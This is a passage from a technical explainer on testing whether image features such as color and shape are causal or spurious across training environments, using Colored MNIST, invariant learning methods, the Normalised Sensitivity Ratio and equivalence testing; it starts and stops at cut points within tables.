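| Whether shape matches the label | 85% / 85% | 100% / 0% |

The bottom row gives the opposite result: color looks causal and shape looks spurious. This division breaks the condition on the label because it puts every flipped label in one environment, where the label never agrees with the digit, while in the other environment it always does. Dividing by color is valid because it produces the same kinds of images as color flip rates of 0 and 1.

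Nobody could tell from the pooled images which of these two divisions is valid. Lin and colleagues show that exactly the same proportions would arise if color were the cause. In that version, the label comes from the color with 15% noise, and the shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. They also prove that for any pooled data of this kind, some other choice of invariant and spurious features would produce the same data.

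They built this second dataset and tested several methods on both. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Test accuracy when shape is causal | Test accuracy when color is causal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

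The method that infers environments did well when shape was causal and very badly when color was, because it treated color as spurious in both cases. Only the method given the true environments did well on both datasets.

Creager and colleagues found the same weakness by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. Their method beat training on the original environments when the noise was above 20%, but failed when it was below 10%. With so little noise, shape predicts the label better than color does, so the reference classifier learns shape and the method divides the images along the wrong feature. When they replaced the reference classifier with one programmed to use only color, the method worked at every level of noise. So somebody has to know, or correctly guess, which feature is spurious before using the method, even though the test is meant to identify that feature.

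Environments based on a correct guess about one spurious feature may not expose the others. Suppose each image also has a colored border that matches the label 80% of the time, independently of the digit's color. If we divide the images by whether the digit's color matches the label, the border still matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, so it passes the test whether or not it is a cause. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) require that no spurious feature, and nothing computed from spurious features, predict the label equally well in all the inferred environments.

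Chen and colleagues also require every inferred environment to have the same proportions of labels. If 80% of the images in one environment had label 1, an image of a 7 there would have label 1 about 92% of the time, compared with 75% when the labels are balanced. Shape would then fail the stricter condition of invariance, but comparing accuracies would not reveal this, because shape would still predict the label correctly for 75% of images. Dividing Colored MNIST by color meets both requirements. Chen and colleagues show that when there are several spurious features, dividing images into a majority that fits the spurious pattern and a minority that doesn't can violate both requirements.

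### How many environments the test needs

Two environments are enough for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, as long as their color flip rates differ. The accuracy of any rule in that model is a linear function of the color flip rate p, such as 0.875 − p/2 for the rule that requires both bits to be 1, so a rule with equal accuracy at two different rates has equal accuracy at all of them. Kamath and colleagues prove the corresponding result for invariance. In principle, rates of 0.10 and 0.11 would be enough, but detecting the small difference in accuracy between them would take far more images.

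Adding more environments does not, in general, guarantee that a spurious feature will look unstable. For example, suppose a dial running from 0 to 1 controls the environment, and the color flip rate stays at 0.2 until the dial reaches 0.25, then rises. Color would look stable even with data from every setting below 0.25, which is infinitely many environments. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the environments change continuously with the dial.

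They also give a condition that rules it out. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and each probability is an *analytic* function of the dial, then almost any two settings are enough. An analytic function's behavior on any short stretch determines it everywhere, so it can't be constant on one stretch and then change. This explains why two environments work for the two-bit model, but people who collect photographs in two countries can't check that the probabilities vary this smoothly.

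When the features are mixed together in the input, as they are in an image, the known guarantees require many more environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models that requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number that the learned representation keeps. With 100 input dimensions, that means more than 199 environments if the representation keeps one dimension and more than 52 if it keeps 50. They call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

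Two environments may not be enough to detect a spurious combination of features. Suppose the label is a number, and that brightness and contrast are both effects of it, each equal to the label times some strength plus independent noise. The strengths are 1 for brightness and 2 for contrast in one environment, and 2 for brightness and 1 for contrast in another. Each feature's link to the label changes, so each fails the test alone. But their sum equals three times the label plus noise in both environments, so a classifier that used the sum would appear stable. A third environment in which both strengths are 1 would reveal the instability, because the sum would be twice the label plus noise.

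In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give a condition for exposing every combination of spurious features in models like this one. It requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, so at least three in the example. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

### Why diversity matters more than number

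The main practical message of Zhou and colleagues is that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. They measure how much environments differ by their *separation*, γ. This is roughly the largest change in the average of a spurious feature between two environments, among examples with the same invariant features.

The theory covers linear models with Gaussian noise. If environments can differ only in how strongly the label affects the spurious features, and those strengths are the same everywhere, the data has the same distribution in every environment. Every set of features then passes the stability test, and more data of the same kind doesn't help separate causal features from spurious ones.

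If the strengths do vary, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to:

k(d − k) / (E γ²)

Here d is the total number of dimensions, k is the number of invariant dimensions, and E is the number of environments. Halving the separation quadruples the data needed. No method can reliably recover the invariant features with fewer than half of the critical number of examples, but some method can with more than twice that number, although it may require an impractical amount of computation.

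Multiplying the formula by E gives the total number of examples across all environments, and E cancels out. So in this setting, spreading the same total over more environments helps only if the new ones differ more from each other. However, the formula assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction, which requires enough environments.

The experiments with artificial data are consistent with this. When Zhou and colleagues raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features they identified correctly rose from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%.

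Their results on images are harder to interpret. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of images in settings they describe as low and high diversity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, low / high | Invariant risk minimization, low / high |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% / 76% | 61% / 84% |
| CelebA (hair color, with sex as the spurious feature) | 76% / 89% | 82% / 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% / 84% | 74% / 86% |

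Invariant risk minimization and ordinary training both improve a lot in the "high diversity" setting. Ordinary training ignores which environment an image came from, so its improvement must come from a change in the pooled images. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting also had a much weaker spurious correlation, which would help any method. The advantage of invariant risk minimization over ordinary training grew only from 7 to 8 points on Colored MNIST, and it shrank on CelebA and Waterbirds. Support for diversity therefore comes mainly from the theory and the artificial data.

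Zhou and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a set of environments is diverse enough to rely on. For each feature, they compute the correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest from the highest. Their estimate of diversity is the median of these differences over all features. For images, they take the features from the second-to-last layer of an ordinarily trained network. If the estimate is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments before collecting more images.

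In the two-bit model, the correlation between color and the label is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, a range of 0.2. For shape it is 0.5 in both, a range of 0. When the candidate features have names, these separate ranges are more useful than their median, because the median would be close to zero if one feature out of ten varied a lot and the other nine were stable.

### When the correlation never breaks

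Sometimes a spurious feature matches the label perfectly in all the labeled data. If every labeled cow stands on grass and every labeled camel on sand, background and shape both predict the label with 100% accuracy in every country, so both pass the test. Dividing the images differently can't help, because no labeled image breaks the pattern.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabeled images in which the features sometimes indicate different labels, such as a set of photographs that includes some cows on sand. The method trains two or more classifiers together, requiring all of them to fit the labeled images but to predict different labels for some of the unlabeled ones. Ideally, one classifier ends up using shape and another the background.

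The classifiers shouldn't disagree everywhere, because shape and background agree in many images. The user therefore sets a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabeled images on which the features disagree. With 1,000 unlabeled images, two classifiers and a bound of 0.1, the method by default picks the 50 images most likely to get "cow" from the first classifier and "camel" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It trains the classifiers to give those answers more confidently, then picks again as they change. The other images don't affect this part of the training.

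Daniels and colleagues tested the method on six image and text datasets while varying the true mix rate. With a bound of 0.1, it beat the alternatives at a mix rate of 0.1 but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above. It did poorly at lower rates, where it forced the classifiers to disagree about pictures on which the features agree. It therefore helps to know roughly how often the features disagree.

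The method produces candidate classifiers but doesn't identify which one uses the causal feature. In these tests, the researchers used the true test labels to match each classifier to a feature. In practice, somebody has to label a few of the new images, which then serve as the missing environment. If half of the animals in them appear against the wrong background, the background rule's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, while a perfect shape rule stays at 100%.

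Labeling a random sample is safer than labeling only the images on which the classifiers disagree. Looking only at disagreements can be misleading if the new labels are noisy and the spurious feature follows the noisy label. This happens in the training images of Colored MNIST, where color usually matches the label when color and shape conflict.

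## Isolating one feature of an image

Researchers can build a single-feature classifier from images that show every feature at once by removing the other features, keeping only a measurement of the feature they are testing, or randomizing the others. With any of these methods, information about another feature can leak in and distort the result.

### Removing the other features

To test shape in Colored MNIST, researchers give the network grayscale digits, as in the experiments where accuracy stayed near 73%. This leaves the handwriting unchanged, but it removes color completely only if red and green digits come out equally bright.

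An ordinary conversion doesn't guarantee that. According to pc-pillow's *Image convert*, a guide to the Python image library Pillow, the library's default formula for the gray value is:

0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Standard grayscale conversion turns a pure red pixel into 76 and a pure green one into 150, on a scale from 0 to 255. This leaves green digits about twice as bright as red ones, so the network can still tell the colors apart. The accuracy measured for "shape" could rise to 80% and 90% in the two training environments instead of holding at 75%, which would make shape look spurious. Averaging the red, green and blue values equally gives 85 for both colors. Using the original, uncolored gray digits is safer still.

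Researchers can check for this leak by painting the same digit red and green, converting both copies to grayscale, and confirming that they are identical. Photographs are harder to repaint, but researchers can train a classifier to recover the removed feature from the processed images. Its accuracy points to a leak only if it is higher than the remaining features alone would allow. In the two Colored MNIST training environments, shape matches color in 65% and 70% of images, so a network could guess the color that often from grayscale digits with no leak. The baselines are therefore 65% and 70% rather than 50%.

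Cutting objects out of photographs has a similar problem. If somebody blacks out a cow along its outline to test the background, the black area still has the shape of a cow. A black rectangle hides the outline but still shows roughly how large the animal was and where it stood.

### Keeping only the feature

Kamath and colleagues trained a color-only network that receives just two numbers, one for red and one for green. One number is 1 and the other is 0, so the network can't learn anything about the handwriting.

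A less careful measurement of color would also contain information about shape. Suppose the network received the average amount of red and green over the whole image. A 1 takes much less ink than an 8, so these averages would depend on the digit as well as its color.

The background or viewpoint of a photograph is harder to measure. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, changed the viewpoint and background of generated images by known amounts and trained a network to estimate those amounts from the image. They then applied this network to real ImageNet photographs and trained a classifier to predict the object's category from the estimates alone. The classifier was right up to eight times as often as chance.

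Mao and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because the generator may not reproduce every way backgrounds and viewpoints vary. But the figure could be too high. The network that estimates the background takes the whole photograph as input, so its estimates may contain some information about the object.

### Randomizing a feature in finished images

Researchers can also leave a feature in the image but randomize it so that it no longer predicts the label. If a coin toss decides the color of every digit, color matches the label only half the time, and a network trained on these images has to use shape. To test color instead, researchers would replace each digit with a random digit of the same color.

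The new values must not depend on the label. If researchers shuffled the colors only among images with the same label, color would still match the label in 80% or 90% of images.

Randomizing the colors keeps the images looking like ordinary colored digits. This matters for an already trained classifier, since a network trained on colored digits might do badly on grayscale ones simply because it has never seen any.

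Repainting a digit changes only its color, but edits to realistic pictures are less precise, as Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) found in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. Their tool, DETECT, adjusts the internal settings of an image generator one at a time and records how much a classifier's output changes. The group of settings they chose scored 0.75 for how cleanly each setting controls a single attribute, compared with 0.54 for an alternative group. Even so, adding or removing glasses can slightly change the nearby shading or the shape of an eyebrow. DETECT ignores these side effects, so it could attribute a change in the output to the glasses when the eyebrow caused it.

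Researchers can use the same methods to isolate combinations of features, which also need testing. All of these methods require someone to name the features first, which can be a substantial task for photographs.

### One rule for all environments

A single-feature classifier also has to learn which label goes with which value of the feature. Researchers can fit one rule and score it in every environment, or fit a new rule in each, but refitting can hide the kind of change the test is meant to find.

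Suppose one environment has a color flip rate of 0.1 and another has a rate of 0.9. A classifier fitted in the first learns that red means label 1, and when refitted in the second, it learns that red means label 0. It is right 90% of the time in both.

| Where the color rule is fitted | Accuracy at flip rate 0.1 | Accuracy at flip rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each environment | 90% | 90% |
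| Only at flip rate 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Only at flip rate 0.9 | 10% | 90% |

If the rule is refitted in each environment, color has stable accuracy and beats shape by 15 points, so it would count as causal even though its relationship to the label has reversed. The refitted accuracy is the larger of the flip rate and 1 minus the flip rate. At flip rates of 0.2 and 0.9, refitted accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, while the accuracy of a rule fitted only in the first environment would fall from 80% to 10%.

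The usual solution is to fit one rule on the pooled data. This doesn't disadvantage a causal feature, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment, so the best rule for the pooled data is also the best rule in each environment. Peters and colleagues justify pooling this way. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) compared several procedures on simulated data and found that fitting one model on the pooled data, then comparing its errors between environments, worked well in a wide variety of settings.

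If the pooled data contains equal numbers of images at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, however, color matches the label in exactly half of the images. The fitted rule could then be "red means 1", "red means 0" or a constant guess, depending on small chance variations in the sample. Color fails the test in each case, because its accuracy is either unstable or no better than a constant guess.

One can also leave out one environment at a time, fit the rule on the others, and score it on the one left out. In this example, the score is 10% both times, so the left-out scores look stable when compared with each other. Each has to be compared with the 90% that the same rule scores where it was fitted. The first of the two methods that Peters and colleagues propose applies this principle by testing whether the errors in the left-out environment are larger than expected from the fit on the others.

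### When refitting is useful

Refitting can reveal a change if researchers compare the refitted rules with the pooled one. *MOTIF* (2026), which predicts the properties of materials, uses a statistic called the Chow test to screen out unstable features:

F = [(S_pooled − S_separate) / ((G − 1)p)] / [S_separate / (N − Gp)]

S_pooled is the total squared error of one regression on all the data, and S_separate is the total when each group has its own regression. G is the number of groups, p is the number of parameters in each regression, and N is the number of examples. A large F means separate regressions reduce the error by more than the extra parameters would explain.

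If each environment has 1,000 images, labels are coded 0 and 1, and color has flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the pooled error for color is about 500 and the separate error is about 180. This gives an F of around 1,770. For shape, F would be around 1.

A test in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) applies the same idea to classifiers. It compares a classifier that receives the feature and the name of the environment with one that receives the feature and shuffled environment names. At flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, knowing the environment would raise the accuracy of a classifier using color from 50% to 90%, but would not improve the accuracy of one using shape.

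Researchers can also compare the refitted rules themselves. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) requires a linear regression to have the same coefficients and the same average squared error in every environment. If we code color and label as −1 and 1, the coefficient for color is 0.8 at a flip rate of 0.1 and −0.8 at a rate of 0.9. The average squared error is 0.36 at both rates, so the reversal shows up only in the coefficient.

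### How a pooled rule can mislead

Researchers using a pooled rule can still miss a change, depending on how they compare its errors. For logistic regression, Peters and colleagues suggest checking whether the average residual is the same in every environment. The residual is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability of label 1. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* includes a similar check. This check would not detect that color is unstable across the two training environments of Colored MNIST.

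The pooled rule predicts a probability of 0.85 for red digits and 0.15 for green ones. The true probabilities differ from these by 0.05, but in opposite directions for the two colors:

| Environment | Average residual, red digits | Average residual, green digits | Average residual, all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color flip rate 0.2 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Color flip rate 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

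Half of the digits in each environment are red, so the differences in residuals cancel when red and green digits are pooled. Comparing accuracies (80% and 90%) reveals the change, as does comparing residuals across environments for each color separately. Zhang and colleagues also warn that tests based on residuals can miss a change in the coefficients.

The opposite mistake can happen when a feature has many values and the environments cover different ranges of them. Suppose the chance of label 1 rises steeply with brightness among dark photographs and then levels off. A straight line fitted to the pooled data will have different errors for dark and bright photographs. If one environment has mostly dark photographs and another mostly bright ones, the line's errors will differ between the environments even though brightness and label are related in the same way in both.

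*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) reduces this problem by fitting a more flexible model and comparing only examples with similar feature values. In simulations with three kinds of causal mechanism, the resulting test wrongly rejected the true causes 6.7%, 6.0% and 8.7% of the time. According to the paper, the test is only approximately calibrated.

### What a trained classifier relies on

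A developer with a trained classifier may also want to know which features it relies on. A common approach is to remove one feature from the test images and measure how much the classifier's accuracy drops.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) isolated shape, texture and color. Smoothing away texture left a standard network with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape, left it with 83%. The paper concludes that such networks do not rely heavily on texture.

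But the loss of accuracy also depends on how much useful information each operation removes. A strong blur can reduce accuracy more than a mild distortion of shape, even if the classifier relies more on shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compared blurring and distortion after matching how much each damaged the information that separates the categories. The networks then appeared to rely more on texture than on shape, whereas the unmatched comparison had suggested the opposite. The ranking of features therefore depends on which operations researchers use and how strongly they apply them.

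### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a method that uses environments to examine a trained model. Its Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) is meant to show which of the features a model relies on are causal and which are spurious. It doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how it works inside:

1. Choose one environment as the reference.
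2. Take an example from another environment and replace the value of one feature with a random value from the reference environment. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Record how far the model's output moves, ignoring the direction. Average this over many examples and replacement values.
4. Repeat this for every environment except the reference.
5. Divide the variance of these averages by the square of their mean.

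The result is the NSR for that feature. A value of zero means the output moves equally far in every environment, which is a sign in this method that the feature is causal. A positive value suggests the feature is spurious.

Suppose a linear model multiplies a feature by 1 and adds the result to its output. If the feature is always 0 in the reference environment, 1 in a second and 3 in a third, the movements are 1 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 1, so the NSR is 1/4. If the model multiplied the feature by 10, the movements would be 10 and 30, with a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, so the NSR would still be 1/4.

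Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the method can detect a spurious feature even if the model gives it little weight. But for a linear model, the NSR depends only on how the feature's values are distributed in each environment, as long as the feature's weight is not zero. It therefore does not measure how much the model relies on the feature. The calculation also doesn't use the labels.

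The method has several conditions:

- **At least three environments.** With two, only one remains after setting aside the reference, and a single average has no variance.
- **Unequal shifts.** The spurious feature's average must lie at different distances from the reference. If it is 1 higher in one environment and 1 lower in another, the output moves equally far in both and the NSR is zero.
- **An unchanged distribution of causal features.** If patients are older at one hospital, age can receive a positive score and look spurious even if it affects the outcome in the same way everywhere.

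The last condition is stricter than anything the stability test requires. For example, if one environment contained more 7s than usual, the NSR could classify shape as spurious.

Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, when these conditions hold, the NSR exactly separates causal from spurious features for linear models and data with Gaussian noise. For small shifts, the score scales roughly with the fourth power of the shift's size, so halving the shift reduces the score to about one-sixteenth.

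Their experiments on artificial data agree with the theory. They measured how often a spurious feature scored higher than a causal one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 100% of the time with at least five environments and shifts at least as large as the variation within an environment. With three environments and symmetrical shifts of 0, 1 and −1, it happened 58% of the time. Changing the last shift to −0.4 raised this to 100%.

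The results on real data are much weaker. A bicycle rental dataset has twelve features, eight of which the researchers counted as causal. Among the seven features that the NSR ranked as most likely to be causal, the best versions of the method were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 67% for seven features chosen at random. In a wine quality dataset, where six of eleven features were causal, the method was right 50–57% of the time, compared with 55% for random choice.

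The bicycle data also doesn't fully meet the method's conditions. The researchers counted temperature as causal, but its average differed by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between environments.

### Why the ratio misses color in Colored MNIST

If we use all three environments of Colored MNIST, there are enough for the NSR, and the distribution of digit shapes is the same in each. But the share of red digits is also the same. With equally common labels and a color flip rate of p, it is:

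0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.5

The flip rate cancels out, so half the digits are red in every environment.

This example uses the environment with a flip rate of 0.2 as the reference. Replacing a digit's color with one drawn at random from that environment changes the color half the time, whichever environment the digit came from. In the two-bit model, the ordinarily trained classifier gives label 1 a probability of about 0.94 for a red 7 and 0.35 for a green 7. Changing the color therefore changes the output by about 0.60, and does so for the digits 0 to 4 as well. Since the color changes in only half the cases, the output changes by 0.30 on average. The same calculation for shape gives 0.15.

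| Feature replaced | Average movement at flip rate 0.1 | Average movement at flip rate 0.9 | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The NSR is zero for both features, so color would count as causal. The average movements are more informative here because they show that the classifier relies about twice as much on color as on shape, a difference that is lost when dividing by the mean.

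The same holds for any classifier and for the full images. Changing a digit from red to green shifts the output by the same amount as changing it back, so the size of the shift depends only on the handwriting. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the distribution of digit shapes is identical across the environments, so the average shift must be identical too.

Even changing the share of red digits might not help. If half the digits in the reference environment are red, a random replacement changes the color half the time, regardless of how many digits are red in the other environments. The NSR for color would stay at zero unless the researchers chose a different reference.

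Recoloring the digits at random and measuring accuracy is a simpler way to find out whether a classifier relies on color in this dataset. The accuracy of a classifier that always follows color would change from 80%, 90% and 10% in the three environments to 50% in all of them, while the accuracy of one that uses only shape would stay at 75%.

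## Deciding whether accuracy has stayed constant

Even when a feature is causal, its measured accuracy in two environments will almost never match exactly, because each measurement uses a finite sample of images. Users of the test therefore need a way to tell a real change from sampling noise. They also need to check more than average accuracy, which can stay the same while the relation between the feature and the label changes.

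### Sampling error

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of a and labels n independent images. Its measured accuracy varies from sample to sample with a standard error of:

√(a(1 − a) / n)

With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.43 percentage points, so about 95% of samples would give an accuracy between 74.2% and 75.8%. The difference in measured accuracy between two environments of this size has a standard error of about 0.61 points, because both measurements vary, so a gap of one point or more would arise by chance about one time in ten.

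Requiring accuracy to match exactly across environments would rule out every useful feature. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments that all have 25% label noise. They changed the noise to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and changed the color flip rates by similar amounts. A training method that requires invariance (see "Training a network to find the stable feature") then produced a constant prediction. Deviations of half a percentage point are typical in samples of about 7,500 images.

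The usual test for a difference starts by assuming that the true accuracies are equal. It reports a change if a gap as large as the observed one would then occur less than 5% of the time. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. To detect a change from a₁ to a₂ with 80% power, each environment needs about this many images:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

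The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Color has accuracies of 80% and 90% in the two training environments of Colored MNIST, and telling these apart takes about 200 images per environment. Telling 80% from 82% takes about 6,000, and 80% from 81% about 25,000. With color flip rates of 0.10 and 0.11, each environment would need about 15,000 images, so it is usually less work to find environments that differ more.

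### Showing that accuracy is stable

Suppose a feature is right on 80% of 200 images from one environment and 82% of 200 images from another. The difference is not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that accuracy has stayed constant. If the true accuracies were 80% and 82%, a test with so few images would miss the change about 92% of the time.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes how often researchers in the life sciences report a non-significant result as "no difference". Such a result is only an absence of evidence for a difference, and it can also occur when a real effect is hard to detect with the available data. The mistake is especially harmful here because a feature that passes the accuracy test counts as causal. If a non-significant difference were enough to pass, a developer could get almost any spurious feature through by collecting very few images.

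*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the accuracies differ by at least some margin, and the data have to show otherwise. Medical researchers use it when, for example, they expect a simpler operation to work about as well as the standard one, as *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains. For two environments, the procedure is:

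1. Before looking at the results, set the largest change in accuracy that would be too small to matter.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy.
3. Call the accuracy stable if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether accuracy has risen by at least the margin, and the other tests whether it has fallen by at least that much. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* shows that checking the interval gives the same answer as running both tests.

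The table applies a margin of 2 points to four invented results.

| Images per environment | Measured accuracies | 90% interval for the change, in points | Significant difference? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80.0% and 82.0% | −4.4 to 8.4 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 75.0% and 75.4% | −0.6 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 75.0% and 75.5% | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 80.0% and 90.0% | 9.2 to 10.8 | Yes | No |

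The top row is inconclusive, and only more images can resolve it. With 100,000 images per environment, the change in accuracy is detectable but small. *Conditional equivalence testing* describes a scheme that tests for a difference first and tests for equivalence only if it finds none, so that scheme would report a difference here. The definition of stable accuracy used here allows changes within a margin, so the feature would pass.

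A margin also helps with small systematic errors, which become statistically significant in large samples. In simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made their method worse at finding the single cause of one variable. They attribute this to a slight bias in the fitted models, which was enough to reject the true cause when there was more data.

Showing stability usually takes more images than detecting a large change. If the true accuracy is a in both environments and the margin is m, an 80% chance of success requires about this many images in each:

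n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2a(1 − a) / m²

At 75% accuracy and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 8,000 images per environment. A 5-point margin needs only about 1,300. A 1-point margin needs about 32,000, so two environments would use nearly all of MNIST's 70,000 digits. The formula assumes that accuracy has not changed at all. If it really differs by 1 point, showing that the difference is below 2 points takes about 23,000 images per environment.

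No statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, so somebody has to decide how much change matters. The paper gives the example of back pain, measured on a 100-millimeter scale. Researchers use a margin of 9 millimeters because that is the change at which patients start to report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal". For image features, the margin should be well below the change expected from a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, color's accuracy changes by 10 percentage points, so a margin of 2 points would work. But if the color flip rates were 0.10 and 0.11, color's accuracy would change by only 1 point, and the same margin would classify it as stable even with unlimited data.

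### Images that are not independent

These sample sizes assume that each image provides separate evidence, but real images often come in groups. For example, in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumors in tissue. The test set had 85,054 small image patches from a hospital left out of training, and all of them came from ten slides.

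If a classifier has trouble with one slide, it will probably mislabel many of that slide's patches. Suppose labeling one patch correctly had a correlation of only 0.01 with labeling another patch from the same slide correctly. With about 8,500 patches per slide, the variance of the measured accuracy would be about 86 times as large as for the same number of independent images. The 85,054 patches would then estimate accuracy only about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole slides instead of patches to calculate the confidence interval, although ten slides is a small number even for that.

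### Variation between training runs

A neural network's accuracy also depends on random choices made in training, such as its starting weights and the order of the images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this effect from sampling error for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on a particular test set differed noticeably between repeated runs, but the runs' true error rates had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points. Most of the variation in test-set accuracy came from runs making independent errors on individual images.

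The paper found more variation when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images, as they often do when comparing environments. For example, Wald and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Camelyon17 four times in the ordinary way, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy at the left-out hospital averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs. A 10-point drop at a new hospital could therefore be due to the random seed alone.

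To reduce this risk, researchers can train the single-feature classifier several times, score each run in every environment, and calculate each run's change in accuracy. They can then average these changes and use the spread to judge how certain the average is. This matters most when they leave one environment out of training. With a standard deviation of 14.4 points, even the average of four runs has a standard error of about 7 points. Testing color in Colored MNIST takes no training, so it doesn't have this problem.

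### Testing many candidates

Testing more features makes it more likely that at least one with stable accuracy will appear unstable by chance. If 20 features all have perfectly stable accuracy and each is tested independently for a difference at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one such false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each of the 20.

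In a difference test, this correction makes it harder to detect a change, so more spurious features will pass. In an equivalence test, it limits the chance of calling an unstable feature stable, so fewer spurious features will pass, but the test needs a larger sample. With 20 candidates, a 2-point margin at 75% accuracy would require about 15,700 images per environment instead of 8,000.

Invariant causal prediction avoids the correction in a different way. Heinze-Deml and colleagues test every set of variables at the same level, but they name a variable as a cause only if it belongs to every set that passes. At the 5% level, the set of true causes passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, no variable outside it can be named as a cause. The chance of naming a false cause is therefore at most 5%, however many sets are tested.

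The drawback of this protection is that the method may not identify any cause. Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied it to birth rates, using continents as environments and nine candidate variables. Three sets passed at the 10% level, but no variable was in all three. One set contained only the death rate of children under five, while the other two included the infant death rate instead. The two rates are so closely correlated that either can stand in for the other. The researchers could conclude that at least one of them was a cause, but they couldn't tell which.

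### Changes that cancel out

Accuracy is an average over all images, so a fall for some can offset a rise for others. Suppose half the photographs in each of two countries show grass and half show sand, and the rule is "grass means cow, sand means camel". If the rule is less accurate on grass photographs in the second country but more accurate on sand photographs by the same amount, its overall accuracy is the same in both countries.

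| Background | Accuracy in the first country | Accuracy in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90% | 60% |
| Sand | 60% | 90% |
| All photographs | 75% | 75% |

The background violates invariance at both of its values, grass and sand. The probability that a photograph shows a cow falls from 90% to 60% with grass and from 40% to 10% with sand. The background still passes the test on accuracy, and more photographs would only make that result look more certain.

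Comparing the loss doesn't help in this case. A classifier trained on the pooled photographs gives "cow" a probability of 75% on grass and 25% on sand. It is equally confident about every picture, so its logarithmic loss depends only on how often it is right, and is about 0.56 in both countries.

Measuring accuracy separately for each value of the feature reveals the change. About 30 photographs of each background per country would be enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 60% with 80% power. The change in label proportions is also a clue, since cows make up 65% of the photographs in the first country and 35% in the second.

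This check needs much more data for features with more values. To show that the accuracy of shape is stable within 2 points for each of the ten digits, researchers would need about 8,000 images of every digit in every environment, more than MNIST contains. They could use a wider margin for individual digits, or combine digits into groups before looking at the results.

### Stable decisions with unstable confidence

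A classifier can also be equally accurate everywhere while its confidence depends on a spurious feature. Kamath and colleagues give an example using two-bit environments with 10% label noise instead of 25%. The color flip rates are 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 in the test environment, so color is right 80% or 75% of the time in training. Shape is right 90% of the time there, which now makes it the better clue.

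Ordinary training produces a classifier that always chooses the label indicated by shape, which makes it right 90% of the time in all three environments. But color still affects its confidence. It gives the label indicated by shape a probability of about 97% when color indicates the same label, and about 72% when the two conflict.

| Color flip rate | Accuracy when shape and color agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Overall accuracy | Squared loss |
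|---|---|---|---|---|
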